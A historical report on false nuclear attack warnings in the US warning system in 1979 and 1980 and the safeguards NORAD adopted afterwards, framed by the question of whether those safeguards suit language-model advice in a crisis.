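# Safeguards adopted after the Cold War's false missile warnings, and whether they suit language-model advice

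## How the US missile warning system worked in 1979

Between 1979 and 1983, computers and satellites in the United States and the Soviet Union gave false warnings of nuclear attack (indications of an attack when none is under way, whatever the cause). Officers recognised the warnings as false before anyone fired a weapon. Older safeguards helped them do so, and others were added afterwards. The question is which of these safeguards would also work for language models that advise officials in a crisis.

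Language-model decision support is the use of a language model to summarise evidence, assess an adversary or propose options. A language model is software that generates text from patterns learned from a very large body of writing. People still make the decision, but they base it partly on the model's text.

Each Cold War safeguard worked at one point between a sensor and a general, and it could catch only errors that passed through that point. This report therefore describes the system's layout first.

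### From the sensors to NORAD

US senators Hart and Goldwater gave an unusually full public description of the warning system after investigating two false warnings in June 1980. Their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), divides the system into sensors, computers with their communication links, and command posts. The report describes the equipment of 1980, and at least one radar had changed since the autumn of 1979.

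The first sign of a launch would come from the infrared satellites of the Defense Support Program, which the United States had deployed in the early 1970s. A burning rocket motor gives off infrared radiation, and the system compared each new signal with signatures from earlier Soviet launches. But other things in the atmosphere and on the ground give off similar radiation. A less sensitive system might have missed a real missile, so operators kept it sensitive and accepted a steady stream of detections that turned out to be harmless.

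Radars came in later and tracked the missile itself. The first to pick up ICBMs, the long-range missiles launched from land, would be the radars of the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS), which dated from the early 1960s. Another radar, PARCS, would pick them up near the end of their flight. A radar called Cobra Dane stood on Shemya, in the Aleutian Islands. The United States had separate radars facing the sea for SLBMs, which are launched from submarines. By 1980 a new type called PAVE PAWS watched the Atlantic and Pacific approaches, while two older radars in Florida covered the Gulf of Mexico. In October 1979 an older radar at Mt. Hebo was still watching for submarine launches in the Pacific. PAVE PAWS at Beale Air Force Base in California later replaced it, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the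 government for Congress.

This order of detection helped officials judge whether a warning was real. On 21 June 1978, a computer mistake in the PARCS system produced a warning that set off a seven-minute emergency conference call. William Odom (1978), military assistant to President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, told his superior in *Daily Report Item* that an attack had looked very unlikely from the start, because PARCS was one of the last systems in the sequence. Earlier sensors should already have reported any real missiles.

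The data went to NORAD, the US–Canadian command that judges whether North America is under missile attack, in its underground complex at Cheyenne Mountain, Colorado. NORAD began networking its warning systems in 1972. By the end of the decade it was running a computer system called 427M, which according to GAO had 84 machines and more than 10 million software instructions. The communications segment received the sensor data and passed messages in and out. A second segment processed and displayed missile warnings, and a third tracked objects in orbit. GAO considered the communications segment the most critical because everything else depended on it. One of that segment's two computers handled live data while the other ran as a backup.

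In 1970 the Air Force and the Joint Chiefs of Staff (the heads of the US armed services) told NORAD to use standard military command computers for its 427M system, but the software for those computers was not designed to work in real time. NORAD's programmers had to write extra routines to compensate, and NORAD had to put off 49 specific warning requirements because the machines had limited capacity. Hart and Goldwater wrote that the system came on line in 1979, whereas GAO, writing in May 1981, still expected it to reach initial operational capability that November. The two dates probably reflect different definitions of being ready. Either way, in late 1979 NORAD was using an unfinished computer system to watch for a nuclear attack.

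### Two routes to the command posts

Four command posts displayed the results: NORAD's own, the Strategic Air Command (SAC) post at Offutt Air Force Base in Nebraska, the National Military Command Center (NMCC) in the Pentagon, and the NMCC's alternate at Fort Ritchie, Maryland. SAC controlled US bombers and land-based missiles, and the NMCC convened emergency conferences.

They did not all receive the same data by the same route. The table follows Hart and Goldwater's account of the arrangement in 1980.

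| Sensor | What it detected, and when | Route to SAC, the NMCC and the alternate |
|---|---|---|
| Infrared satellites | Heat of ICBM and SLBM motors, shortly after launch | Direct, and again through NORAD |
| PAVE PAWS radar | SLBMs off the east and west coasts, within minutes of launch | Direct, and again through NORAD |
| Older Florida radars | SLBMs from the Gulf of Mexico | Through NORAD only |
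| BMEWS radars | ICBMs, several minutes after PAVE PAWS would detect SLBMs | Through NORAD only |
| PARCS radar | ICBMs in the last phase of flight | Through NORAD only |

For a submarine attack, a duty officer at SAC had two displays, one showing data straight from the sensors and the other showing NORAD's analysis. If NORAD's display showed many missiles while the direct one showed none, the fault was probably at NORAD or on the line from it. This happened in June 1980, when false missile counts reached SAC and the NMCC only on the circuit from NORAD.

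The two displays drew on the same satellites and the same radar. Comparing them could expose a mistake in NORAD's computing or communications, but a satellite that mistook a natural source of heat for a rocket would cause the same error on both. Catching that error required comparing the satellite data with radar data. For ICBMs, the relevant radars reported only to NORAD, so officers elsewhere could check the heat signal themselves but had to rely on NORAD's account of the radar data.

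The same was probably true of the Mt. Hebo radar in 1979. Hart and Goldwater named only the satellites and PAVE PAWS as having direct lines to all four posts, and the remaining older radars had none.

The satellites also depended on ground stations and the lines from them. After President Carter visited the NMCC in January 1978, Odom (1978) noted in *Items of Interest from the NMCC Visit* that Carter seemed not to have known about some of the satellites' vulnerabilities. The Joint Chiefs' staff then wrote an exercise in which Soviet saboteurs cut the satellites' ground links at two sites in Colorado, an Air Force base and an AT&T facility. The exercise appears in a collection of declassified documents from the National Security Archive (2024), a research institute at George Washington University. Such a break could cut off infrared data to several command posts at once, however many displays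 they had.

### How much time there was

A land-based intercontinental missile from the Soviet Union would take about 30 minutes to arrive. A submarine-launched missile could take much less, depending on how close the submarine was.

Warning time is shorter than flight time because a sensor has to detect the missile first. The National Security Archive's *False Warnings of Soviet Missile Attacks during 1979-80 Led to Alert Actions* (2012) gives warning times of 25 to 30 minutes for the satellites and about 15 minutes for BMEWS. For launches from submarines off the North American coast, the radars of the 1960s gave three to seven minutes of warning.

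Officials planned for less warning time than the satellites could provide at best. In October 1977, after Carter had taken part in a simulated missile attack, Deputy Secretary of Defense Charles Duncan wrote to him that time in a real crisis might be quite short. The National Security Archive's 2024 collection gives warning times of 17 minutes for ICBMs and a little over five for SLBMs. The 17 minutes is close to the BMEWS figure, so it may count from when radar confirmed the satellites' warning.

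A 1975 RAND report estimated that Minuteman missiles, the main US ICBMs, would reach high altitude about seven minutes after the president decided to launch. A 17-minute warning therefore left roughly ten minutes to assess it, find the president, explain the options and get a decision. With an SLBM warning of about five minutes, the missiles could not reach high altitude in time even if the president decided immediately.

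At four in the morning on 3 October 1979, the National Military Command Center telephoned Colonel Odom to tell him that a warning system had detected a submarine-launched ballistic missile off the coast of Oregon. The radar at Mt. Hebo had in fact picked up a spent rocket body that was about to fall out of orbit. Odom later told Brzezinski that the call made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022).

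A few SLBMs could also destroy much of the warning system itself, including ground radars and command posts. Hart and Goldwater concluded that the full system might be available only between the first detection and the first impact. After that, the United States would have to rely on whatever had survived, mainly command posts already in the air.

### Launch under attack, and why the bombers moved first

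These times mattered so much because the United States might fire its own missiles after sensors had detected an attack but before the first warhead landed. This was called launch under attack, and the Joint Chiefs defined launch on warning in the same words. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer who became a leading critic of the practice, said SAC used "launch under attack" only for a launch that waited for confirmation, though not for evidence of massive destruction. The National Security Archive (2019) reports both usages. It also reports that launch under attack had recently entered the US nuclear war plan by the autumn of 1979. On 9 November that year, NORAD's computers displayed a large Soviet attack that did not exist.

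The option to launch on warning was meant to deter a Soviet attack. Harold Brown, Carter's secretary of defense, had argued in 1970 that it would make a strike on the Minuteman fields "a relatively risky and unattractive" idea for Soviet planners, because their missiles might hit empty silos. Without the option, the United States would have to absorb the attack and retaliate with whatever was left.

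Odom thought the launch-under-attack option should be removed from the plan. He argued that the US missiles would hit empty Soviet silos, and that their explosions could destroy US warheads arriving in a later wave. He also objected that the sensors and computers were "just not good enough" to establish that an attack on the US missile fields was really under way. Under this option, a false warning could therefore lead to a real launch. Around 1960, analysts working for the National Security Council had already doubted that the United States should launch missiles solely on information from a warning system, because ICBMs cannot be recalled.

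Officials disregarded Odom's advice. Blair later argued that adopting launch under attack weakened an older safeguard, waiting for confirmation that an attack was in progress or had already happened. He seems right about the incentives, even if one accepts Brown's case for deterrence, because every minute officers spend checking leaves them one less minute to launch.

Bombers, unlike missiles, can turn back, which makes an early order much less dangerous, but they are vulnerable on the ground. If a submarine fired at a bomber base, the crews would have only a few minutes to reach their aircraft, start the engines and get clear, so SAC had them start engines on very weak evidence. Hart and Goldwater considered this prudent, and stressed that starting engines did not lead automatically to an attack mission, which required many further steps by senior civilian and military leaders. A warning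 could therefore justify moving bombers even when it fell far short of justifying a missile launch.

### Which safeguards came first

The threat assessment conference, a call that brings in senior officers to judge a possible attack, was in use before the false warnings of 1979 and 1980. Odom's note of June 1978 describes the PARCS error as the third threat assessment call of that year. Hart and Goldwater list another for 3 October 1979, five weeks before the November incident.

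The highest level of conference, which brings in the president, is older still. A May 1977 memorandum from the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, *Exercise IVORY ITEM*, announced a no-notice exercise to test its procedures. A follow-up with the same title records that the first run familiarised participants with "the NORAD threat assessment function", so that role also predated 1979.

Before 9 November 1979 the United States already had:

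- two kinds of sensor that detect different physical effects, heat and radar reflection, which Hart and Goldwater called a fundamental design feature "for many years";
- warning conferences at rising levels of seniority, from duty officers up to the president;
- an assessment by NORAD of whether a threat was real.

The direct lines from sensors to the other command posts were working by June 1980. Hart and Goldwater do not list them among that year's repairs, so at least the satellite lines may well be older than the incidents.

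After the incidents came:

- a separate test facility in Colorado Springs, which began operating in September 1980, so that engineers no longer tested software on the live system;
- programs that trace each message through its preparation at NORAD, with added error-checking codes;
- a display that shows NORAD's officers what their computers are sending to the other posts, and an alarm for any active warning message;
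- a new format for routine line checks, without the fields for numbers of attacking missiles;
- an instruction to SAC's duty officer to compare direct sensor data with NORAD's, under most conditions, before alerting the bomber force;
- a continuous voice link between SAC, NORAD and the NMCC, set up after the false warning of 3 June 1980;
- a requirement that NORAD's commander determine that the country is under attack before forces go beyond precautionary measures.

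## Keeping test data out of the live warning system

On 9 November 1979 the displays in NORAD's command post at Cheyenne Mountain showed a mass missile attack on North America. Staff were testing the unfinished 427M computers with a program that simulated a Soviet attack, and its output had got into the live display. The system automatically passed the warning to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain, as designed. The same attack appeared on screens at SAC and in the Pentagon.

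The fullest account from the time is a top-secret memorandum that Defense Secretary Harold Brown wrote for President Carter. Odom (1979) forwarded it to Brzezinski on 21 November. In *NORAD False Alarm*, he wrote that Brown added little to what Carter had already heard, but that the president should have the longer version "if only for the record".

### The first eight minutes

Nothing on the screen marked the attack as a simulation. Brown wrote that NORAD's staff could not tell at once that it was false, so they began the alerting and checking procedures for a mass raid. At the NMCC, the deputy director for operations called a threat assessment conference.

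Within a minute, officers at SAC and the NMCC began to doubt the warning because NORAD's display did not match the data coming directly from the sensors. The infrared satellites and their transmission links were working normally but showed none of the launches. The radars were also working and had found no submarine-launched missiles, although NORAD's display showed more than 200 on the way. Officers at NORAD noticed the same inconsistencies after about a minute. They needed to know that the sensors were working because a broken radar would also have shown nothing.

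Brown said the conference had conclusively judged the threat false less than six minutes after the first alarm. Nobody convened a missile attack conference, which would have brought in the president. Senator Hart later asked NORAD why Carter and Brown had not heard about the warning at the time. The National Security Archive reported in 2012 that NORAD's officers replied that they had seen "a very high probability" almost from the outset that the warning was false.

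Two other sources give eight minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* reports that the test data ran for three minutes and that NORAD took eight to assess that no strategic attack was under way. It is a short notice that misdates the film *WarGames* to 1980, so its details need some caution. Eight minutes is compatible with Brown's figure if the conference decided a couple of minutes before NORAD issued a formal assessment.

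The second source seems to give the opposite account. In 2020 the National Security Archive released documents under a headline claiming that, eight minutes after the warning, NORAD had concluded "Attack Was Underway". The interval and wording are almost the same as the Historical Foundation's, but the "no" is missing. The most likely explanation is an error in the headline or in an underlying document. If NORAD had reached that conclusion, the next step would have been a missile attack conference, but Hart and Goldwater found in October 1980 that nobody had ever convened one.

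The sources also disagree about the number of missiles. Brown's figure of over 200 counts only submarine-launched missiles, which he cited as an example of what the radars should have seen. The 2020 headline gives 1,400 ballistic missiles of all kinds. Both could be right, because a simulated all-out attack would have included land-based missiles. UPI (2019) reported "hundreds".

The disagreement about the bombers is more serious. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, wrote that bomber crews went to their planes and missile crews went on heightened alert. Kimball (2019), in *Nuclear False Warnings and the Risk of Catastrophe*, wrote that US bomber and missile forces "went on full alert". But Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated and nobody had ordered a higher alert for any nuclear forces, although ten fighters and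 the president's airborne command post did take off.

Brown's version is probably right. He did have a reason to sound reassuring. His memorandum ends with points to stress if Congress, the press or allies asked questions, and the first is that the strategic nuclear forces were never activated. But he was writing in secret to the president about orders that many officers would have known of, so a false statement would have been easy to expose. The National Security Archive's 2012 account of that day also lists only the fighters and the command post. Later writers may have confused November with June 1980, when SAC did send its bomber crews out to start their engines.

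The officers also had some luck. Wright argued that relations with Moscow were calm enough for people to be sceptical from the start, and that the incident would have been much more serious if the radars had happened to detect unrelated launches. The calm was only relative, since the National Security Archive describes relations that had already worsened during 1979. The coincidence that worried Wright was plausible, because four months later, on 15 March 1980, Soviet forces fired four submarine missiles from the Kuril Islands in a training exercise, and one missile's path was unusual enough to trigger its own threat assessment conference.

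### Brzezinski's phone call

The best-known story about 9 November is in *From the Shadows*, the 1996 memoir of Robert Gates, a former National Security Council staff member who later ran the CIA. Gates wrote that Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to tell him that 250 Soviet missiles were on their way. Brzezinski knew that the president would have between three and seven minutes to order retaliation. He told Odom to confirm the launch and the targets, and to make sure that SAC was getting its planes into the air. Odom rang back to report 2,200 missiles. Brzezinski let his wife sleep, since he expected everyone to be dead in half an hour. One minute before he meant to call Carter, Odom rang a third time to say that other warning systems showed no launches.

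Gates heard this story from Brzezinski and published it 17 years after the event, and several details fit badly with the documents. According to Brown, officers in the NMCC realized within a minute that the display was wrong, so a second call announcing a much bigger attack would have gone out after the doubts had started. Odom's covering note of 21 November, addressed to Brzezinski, contains no hint that the two men had shared such a night, though a dry covering note is weak evidence either way. Defense officials told reporters at the time that the alert was not urgent enough to notify top officials, according to a story that survives as NTI's *Error Alerts U.S. Forces To a False Missile Attack* (1979). In 2012 the National Security Archive accepted the phone call as real and treated the officials' statement as misleading.

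The hour is also doubtful. UPI put the alarm at 3 a.m. at NORAD in Colorado, which would have been 5 a.m. for Brzezinski in Washington. That conflicts with the time given in the story of the call, so one of the two must be wrong. UPI may have taken its time from that story.

Odom did have nights like this. Five weeks before the November incident, the NMCC called him about a supposed missile off Oregon. On 3 June 1980 false warnings began at 2:26 a.m. Washington time, and Odom wrote that he had monitored the conference call and found it "eerie". The missile counts in June came from a fault that put the digit 2 in place of zeros. Gates's figure of 2,200 looks like a result of that fault, although 250 does not. The exercise tapes at the end of Gates's story were part of only the November incident. Brzezinski or Gates may have merged two or three false alarms into one. This is a guess, but the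 story is too uncertain to show that the United States came within a minute of waking the president on 9 November.

### Why "the wrong tape" is doubtful

After Pentagon briefings, newspapers reported that someone at NORAD had loaded a training tape into the live computer by mistake. Wright and UPI repeated versions of this decades later. The National Security Archive calls it a distortion, because the apparent attack came from software that was already being used to test the 427M system and that "was inexplicably transferred into the regular warning display". The State Department gave NATO allies a similar explanation on 28 November 1979, saying that part of a test tape had been transmitted by mistake and that no operator had made an error. So a tape probably existed, but there is little evidence that someone picked up the wrong one.

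NORAD spent four months trying to find out what had happened. It set up a review board modelled on the boards that investigate aircraft accidents, and the board ran its last test on 14 February 1980. Hartinger (1980), NORAD's commander, reported the result to the Air Force chief of staff on 14 March. The investigators could not reproduce the 9 November failure of a machine called the Message Generator Recorder. Hartinger left open whether the cause was human error, computer error or both.

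*Test Control Flight keeps defense exercises from becoming reality*, a US military public affairs article by Smith, gives a third version, in which testers meant to use an offline backup but ran the scenario on the operational system. That mistake is plausible, but Smith's account does not settle the cause, because he also wrote that the warning reached the president and nearly started a world war, which Brown's memorandum contradicts.

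NORAD did not know how the test data had entered the live warning system, so it needed a remedy that would work whatever the cause. If it had known that a technician had loaded the wrong tape, clearer labels and better training might have been enough.

### The ban on unannounced connections

The first remedy was a rule that nobody could connect the test computer to the main system again without coordinating with everyone concerned and warning them in advance. Brown told Carter that this had eliminated the possibility of another such incident. He was too confident. NORAD's board was still looking for the cause when he wrote, and requiring notice of a connection does not stop data from leaking across it.

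Simulated data passed as real twice in the following March, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980).

On 5 March, engineers were checking a new PAVE PAWS radar on the west coast that was not yet in service, while a NORAD general watched. The first two simulations went well. Soon after the third began, the radar's computer classified one simulated target as real and reported it to NORAD. A minute later NORAD convened a missile display conference, the lowest level of warning conference. Its officers recognised the error immediately.

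The test on 6 March involved an infrared satellite, NORAD, SAC and the NMCC. The organisers told all participants 72 hours ahead, switched on lights at NORAD to show that a test was in progress, and opened a voice line to every user. But an operator at a ground station in Australia put a switch in the wrong position, and test data went out as real. The Joint Chiefs' staff blamed that operator, while William Perry, the Pentagon's research chief, wrote in a memorandum that an operator at Buckley, in Colorado, was to blame for giving the station the wrong order. The people on the voice line recognised the test data immediately. NORAD held a missile display conference four minutes after the order to throw the switch, and no forces reacted.

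Test data still got into the live system on 6 March, but the precautions made it easy to recognise. Everyone was expecting simulated missiles, whereas on 9 November NORAD's staff had seen what looked like a real attack and had no reason to expect a simulation. Perry still sent an assistant secretary, Gerald Dinneen, to NORAD straight away to review the situation and recommend further corrections.

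### A separate test facility

NORAD had wanted a stronger safeguard than a rule before the false warnings occurred. Its officers told Hart that they had seen the danger of testing on the 427M computers and had asked for an auxiliary system isolated from the live one, but the request was refused for "lack of funds".

After the false warnings, NORAD got funding for an off-site test facility in Colorado Springs, which it built for $16 million using computers leased from Honeywell and some equipment bought from Ford Aerospace. GAO described it as a functional equivalent of the 427M system in the mountain. The Pentagon completed the approvals in less than two months, instead of the usual 12 to 18. The facility was first usable on 29 September 1980, with full operation planned for March 1981. It also let NORAD finish developing the 427M system, including testing the software under heavy load, without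 disrupting missile warning.

Hart and Goldwater described the facility as "electrically and physically separated" from Cheyenne Mountain. This separation is a better safeguard than the ban because it does not rely on anyone remembering to do something. If no wire runs from the test computer to the live display, no careless technician, software bug or faulty recorder can put a simulated attack on the commander's screen. NORAD did not need to work out what went wrong on 9 November to be protected from a repeat. GAO concluded that this type of false alert should not recur.

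GAO's conclusion holds for tests run in the separate building, but some tests have to include the real system. Engineers have to check that a new radar can communicate with NORAD, and officers have to practise on the equipment they would use in a war. Neither of the March leaks started in NORAD's test computer, so a separate copy of the 427M would not have stopped them. One came from a radar and the other passed through a satellite ground station.

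Some faults also exist only in the live equipment. On 6 June 1980 NORAD ran its operational system in the configuration used three days earlier, hoping to reproduce a false warning and trace its cause. The false warning recurred, and SAC's bomber crews again went out to start their engines. A separate test system in Colorado Springs might not have reproduced the fault, because the faulty chip was in the equipment inside Cheyenne Mountain. Software that passes its tests must also eventually move to the live system, along with any errors the testers missed.

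In 1980 the Air Force set up a unit for exercises on live equipment, which became the Test Control Flight. Many years later, Smith described it as having 18 members, at least six of whom took part in any exercise, and handling about 150 test and exercise configurations a year. The unit reconfigured the warning systems so that radars and operations centres could take part without releasing test data into the live network, and it kept all participants on one conference call throughout. Smith reported that nothing had gone wrong in any exercise the unit had overseen, which is a good record if accurate, but the claim rests on the unit's own account.

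Announcing a test helps officers recognise leaked test data quickly, but it might also make them slower to believe a real warning that arrives during the exercise. Separate equipment avoids this problem because the people on watch never see the test.

In January 2018 people in Hawaii received an official warning of an incoming missile because someone mistook a drill for a real attack. Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip* reported one view that earlier false alarms had been more dangerous, because Hawaii's did not reach the military chain of command or the government's decision-makers. But the people who received it had no satellite or radar display to check it against. A separate test computer cannot prevent this mistake, because a person who takes a drill for an attack can send a false warning through a live system that is working correctly.

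## Checking the messages sent between command posts

In late May 1980, less than seven months after the test-data incident, NORAD began sending false attack counts even though no test was running. The fault was in the live equipment, in the last machine a warning passed through before it left Cheyenne Mountain.

NORAD constantly sent messages to SAC, the NMCC, the alternate command post at Fort Ritchie and the Canadian headquarters in Ottawa to check that the lines were open. The messages had the same format as a real attack report, but with zeros in place of the number of missiles. As long as the zeros kept coming, an officer at SAC knew that the line worked and that NORAD had nothing to report.

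A minicomputer called a multiplexer assembled these messages. Harold Brown explained the fault to President Carter on 7 June in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980). NORAD's system had two channels, each with its own minicomputer. Channel B was in use when its minicomputer began putting 2s into the string of zeros. The receiving posts automatically displayed whatever arrived. Hart and Goldwater add that the 2s appeared at random posts and in random parts of the message.

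### The 46-cent chip

Investigators traced the fault to one integrated circuit, a type 74175, in a minicomputer made by Data General. The circuit cost 46 cents, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). A 74175 stores four bits (binary digits), enough for one decimal digit. Zero is 0000 and two is 0010, so a single bit that wrongly came on would turn a 0 into a 2. That fits most of the false counts, such as 200 and 2,020, but not the 9,000 on 28 May or the 6 on 6 June, since a nine or a six needs two wrong bits. Borning (1987), in *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War*, wrote of "random digits" instead of 2s, which may be more accurate.

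Ford Aerospace, working with NORAD's engineers, concluded that the chip had caused the June events, but the evidence was good rather than complete. Four separate examinations found that tarnish on the chip's pins had played no part. In July Brown told Carter that NORAD had not managed to make the circuit fail again in tests, which can happen when a part fails only now and then. The Air Force meanwhile checked more than 3,000 wires, corrected the wiring errors it found, and had the power distribution to the equipment rewired. NORAD could not be sure that replacing one chip would end the trouble, so it also needed checks that would catch a wrong number from any faulty part.

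### Three false warnings in ten days

For six seconds on 28 May, SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles, attributed to the BMEWS radars. The alternate command post's display showed 9,000 for about as long. Brown told Carter that the two displays appeared at nearly the same time, but Budura (1980) wrote in *3/6 June False Indications*, a talking paper for NORAD's operations staff, that they came at different times. Both accounts can be true if the displays appeared a few seconds apart. Nobody alerted any forces, but NORAD opened a technical investigation. NORAD's spokesmen told Hart and Goldwater that computers or communications equipment sent out false information perhaps two or three times a year. Nobody kept records of these incidents before June 1980.

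The second incident began at 2:25 or 2:26 a.m. Washington time on 3 June. The timeline combines the accounts of Brown, Budura and the senators, and counts from when the first false missiles appeared on SAC's screen.

| Minutes | 3 June 1980 |
|---|---|
| −4 | The NMCC's display shows missiles on paths that do not threaten North America, and clears within seconds |
| 0 | SAC's display shows two SLBMs, and 18 seconds later far more; the count reaches 200 |
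| 2 | SAC sends its bomber crews to start their engines |
| 6 | SAC's display shows 2,020 ICBMs |
| 12 | The NMCC's display shows 200 SLBMs |
| 14 | The NMCC convenes a missile display conference; its screen then shows 220 ICBMs, all of them already landed |
| About 18 | The false counts stop, apparently because NORAD switched off its outgoing data |
| 24 | The NMCC moves up to a threat assessment conference |
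| 26 | The Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
| 32 | The conference ends, and SAC ends its alert a minute later |

Borning instead places the order to start engines after the false counts at the Pentagon, and says the whole alert was cancelled after three minutes and 12 seconds. He took most of his account from Hart and Goldwater, who put the engine order first. Brown and Budura both say the episode lasted about half an hour, and their version is better because they wrote within weeks of it. Borning's figure may be the time until SAC told the crews to shut down their engines.

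Three days later, on the afternoon of 6 June, the fault came back.

| Minutes | 6 June 1980 |
|---|---|
| 0 | SAC's display shows 2,000 ICBMs; within seconds the NMCC's shows 6 missiles and the alternate post's shows 2,020 |
| 2 | SAC's crews start their engines again, and the NMCC convenes a missile display conference |
| 3½ | NORAD formally reports no confidence in the warning |
| 4 | The conference ends |
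| 14 | The last false counts disappear |
| 17 | SAC ends its alert |

The senators put the start at 3:38 p.m., while Budura's time converts to 3:49 p.m. if he was using Greenwich Mean Time. GAO lists a threat assessment conference for that day, 6 June, almost certainly in error. *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a White House memorandum written the same day, records that officers kept the incident below that level, and the senators' list of such conferences has no entry for that date.

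### Why NORAD's own screens stayed clear

Throughout the false alarm, the people best placed to judge an attack saw no sign of one. NORAD's main computers received the sensor data and correctly found no missiles. The data then went to the screens inside Cheyenne Mountain on one path and to everyone else on a second path, which ran through the multiplexer and contained the bad chip.

When SAC called on 3 June to ask about the missiles on its display, NORAD's officers answered that they had no sign of any. This was true of their own screens, but they could not see what their equipment was sending to SAC. Both sides therefore learned from the call that something was wrong, but not where. A fact sheet of 4 June, which Brzezinski (1980) circulated to the Pentagon the next day, still listed the cause as undetermined.

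The fault was easier to recognise because it was erratic. A real warning would have given every post the same numbers, and those numbers would have risen in a plausible way as more missiles came into view. On 3 June, SAC's warning showed 2,020 missiles in the air while the NMCC's showed none. A few minutes later, the NMCC's showed a couple of hundred that had supposedly already exploded. Brown (1980), in *False Missile Alerts*, wrote that the right people recognised the warning as false within two or three minutes. If the chip had put the same believable number into every message, the posts would have received matching warnings, and their officers would have had only the sensors to check the warning against.

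### What an error-detecting code can catch

Borning pointed out that the line-check messages carried none of the standard codes for detecting errors. GAO also partly blamed insufficient software checks on outgoing warnings. NORAD added two kinds of code after June, with advice from Bolt, Beranek and Newman.

The simpler kind is a parity bit. The sender adds one bit, chosen to make the total number of 1s in the message even, and the receiver counts them. If a fault turns 0000 into 0010, the count is odd and the receiver can tell the message is bad. But if a fault turns 0000 into 0110, the count is still even because two bits have changed, and the receiver misses the error.

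A cyclic redundancy check is stronger. Sender and receiver agree on a fixed binary number, and the sender divides the message by it and attaches the remainder. The division uses no carrying or borrowing, so two equal digits give 0 and two different digits give 1.

Take a toy message of five bits, a 1 to mark the start and then the number of missiles, which is zero: 10000. Let the agreed number be 1011. The sender adds three zeros to make room for the remainder, then repeatedly lines up 1011 under the leftmost 1 and combines the digits:

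```
10000000
1011
--------
00110000
  1011
--------
00011100
   1011
--------
00001010
    1011
--------
00000001
```

The last three digits, 001, are the remainder, so the sender transmits 10000 followed by 001. The receiver divides all eight bits by 1011. If no bits have changed in transit, the remainder is 000 and the receiver accepts the message.

If a bad chip changes the zero to a two after the sender has worked out the code, the receiver gets 10010 followed by 001. Dividing this by 1011 leaves a remainder of 110, and the receiver discards the message because the remainder is not zero. The check also catches the six that the parity bit missed, which leaves a remainder of 001.

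Suppose instead that the chip makes the same change before the sender works out the code. The sender now divides 10010, gets 111, and transmits 10010 followed by 111. The receiver divides, finds a remainder of 000, and displays two missiles. The code works correctly, but it only detects changes made after the sender computes it, and the message was already false by then.

A three-bit code is too short for real use because about one randomly garbled message in eight would pass it. With 16 bits, about one in 65,000 would. But even a longer code would have missed the June fault if NORAD computed it after the error entered the message. Hart and Goldwater call the new codes an extension of "end-to-end" checking, which suggests that NORAD computed them well before the message reached the line, but they do not say where. Budura places the bad chip on a transmitter interface board, the circuitry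 that passes finished messages to the line. If he is right, even a code computed by software in the same minicomputer would have exposed the 2s, but one generated by hardware beyond the chip would have been computed from the corrupted message and so would have matched it.

A code of this kind would not have helped on 9 November 1979. The simulated attack entered the system well before the point where a code would have been added, so every message about it would have carried a valid code.

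NORAD's message-tracing programs check some of what happens before the code is applied, by comparing what goes out with what came in. They can catch a number that changes inside NORAD, if they compare the message as it actually leaves. Like the code, they can't detect a number that was already false when it entered.

### Why the software trap failed on 6 June

NORAD had already tried a software remedy between the two June alerts. Brown told Carter that the computer program had been changed to recognise a repeat of the error, with an automatic interrupt to keep spurious data from going out. On 6 June this "software trap", as Budura calls it, did not stop the false counts from reaching three command posts.

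Neither Brown nor Budura explains why the trap missed the 2s. Given the chip's position, the most likely reason is that the trap checked each message in the computer's memory, before the chip on the interface board corrupted it. The trap would then have read only zeros and let the message go. To catch the 2s, it would have had to read back what was on the outgoing line.

Engineers may instead have written the trap to recognise only the particular numbers of 3 June, since they wrote it within three days, while others were still looking for the cause. Such a trap would have missed the 6 at the NMCC, but it should have caught the 2,020 at the alternate post, because SAC had seen 2,020 on both earlier occasions. Brown said the change did not "immediately" identify the error, so it may have worked too late. False counts kept appearing for 14 minutes, so it cannot have worked well.

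NORAD also took a risk that day by repeating the arrangement of 3 June with the suspect minicomputer still connected to the command posts. The engineers hoped to provoke the fault, and the trap was the only new measure to keep it from affecting the screens at SAC.

### A line check without missile counts

The simplest and most effective repair was to replace NORAD's blank attack reports with an ordinary communications test message, which gives the state of the circuit and has no field for a number of missiles. If a faulty chip wrote 2s into this message, someone would have to find out why the line check was garbled, but no display would show an attack. To cause a false warning, a fault would have to produce the whole structure of a warning message, which is far less likely than changing one digit in a message that already has that structure.

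The old design had the advantage of testing more than the line, because a blank attack report used the same fields as a real one. That is why the faulty chip was discovered in peacetime. With the new format, a fault in the part of the equipment that writes missile counts might stay hidden until NORAD had a real count to send. This risk is a reason to test those fields separately, after telling the receiving posts, rather than to resume sending blank attack reports around the clock.

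The change of format also made the new alarm for active warning messages practical. Messages in the attack format used to go out continuously, so the alarm would have had to check each one for a count other than zero. Now any message in that format is unusual. The alarm's monitors are on the critical lines feeding the warning displays, so they respond to the messages that actually leave the building, including any errors introduced by a faulty chip.

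According to GAO, NORAD's commander now also releases all outgoing warning messages. With the new display of those messages, the officer who took SAC's call on 3 June could have seen that NORAD was sending out a count of 200 missiles that the sensors had not reported, and told SAC that the fault was at NORAD's end. The display and the alarm save time in finding out where a false count came from, but they do not hold messages back. A false count produced after the commander's release would still reach SAC at the same moment NORAD saw it.

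### The backup computer

These changes took weeks or months to install. Right after the second alert, NORAD switched to a standby machine, the Mission Essential Backup Unit, which had completely different hardware and software and did not use the suspect minicomputer. In the Department of Defense's *False Alerts* (1980), Brown told Carter that NORAD had suspended use of the 427M as its main means of sending warnings to the other command posts. The backup was still serving that purpose on 21 July, pending proof that the repairs worked.

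The 427M already had a spare channel with its own minicomputer, and switching to it would have bypassed a single bad chip. But both channels shared a design that used blank attack reports and lacked error codes, so the switch would not have fixed those flaws. It also would not have helped if the engineers had blamed the wrong part. Moving to a different machine protected against more kinds of mistake, including some that nobody had found.

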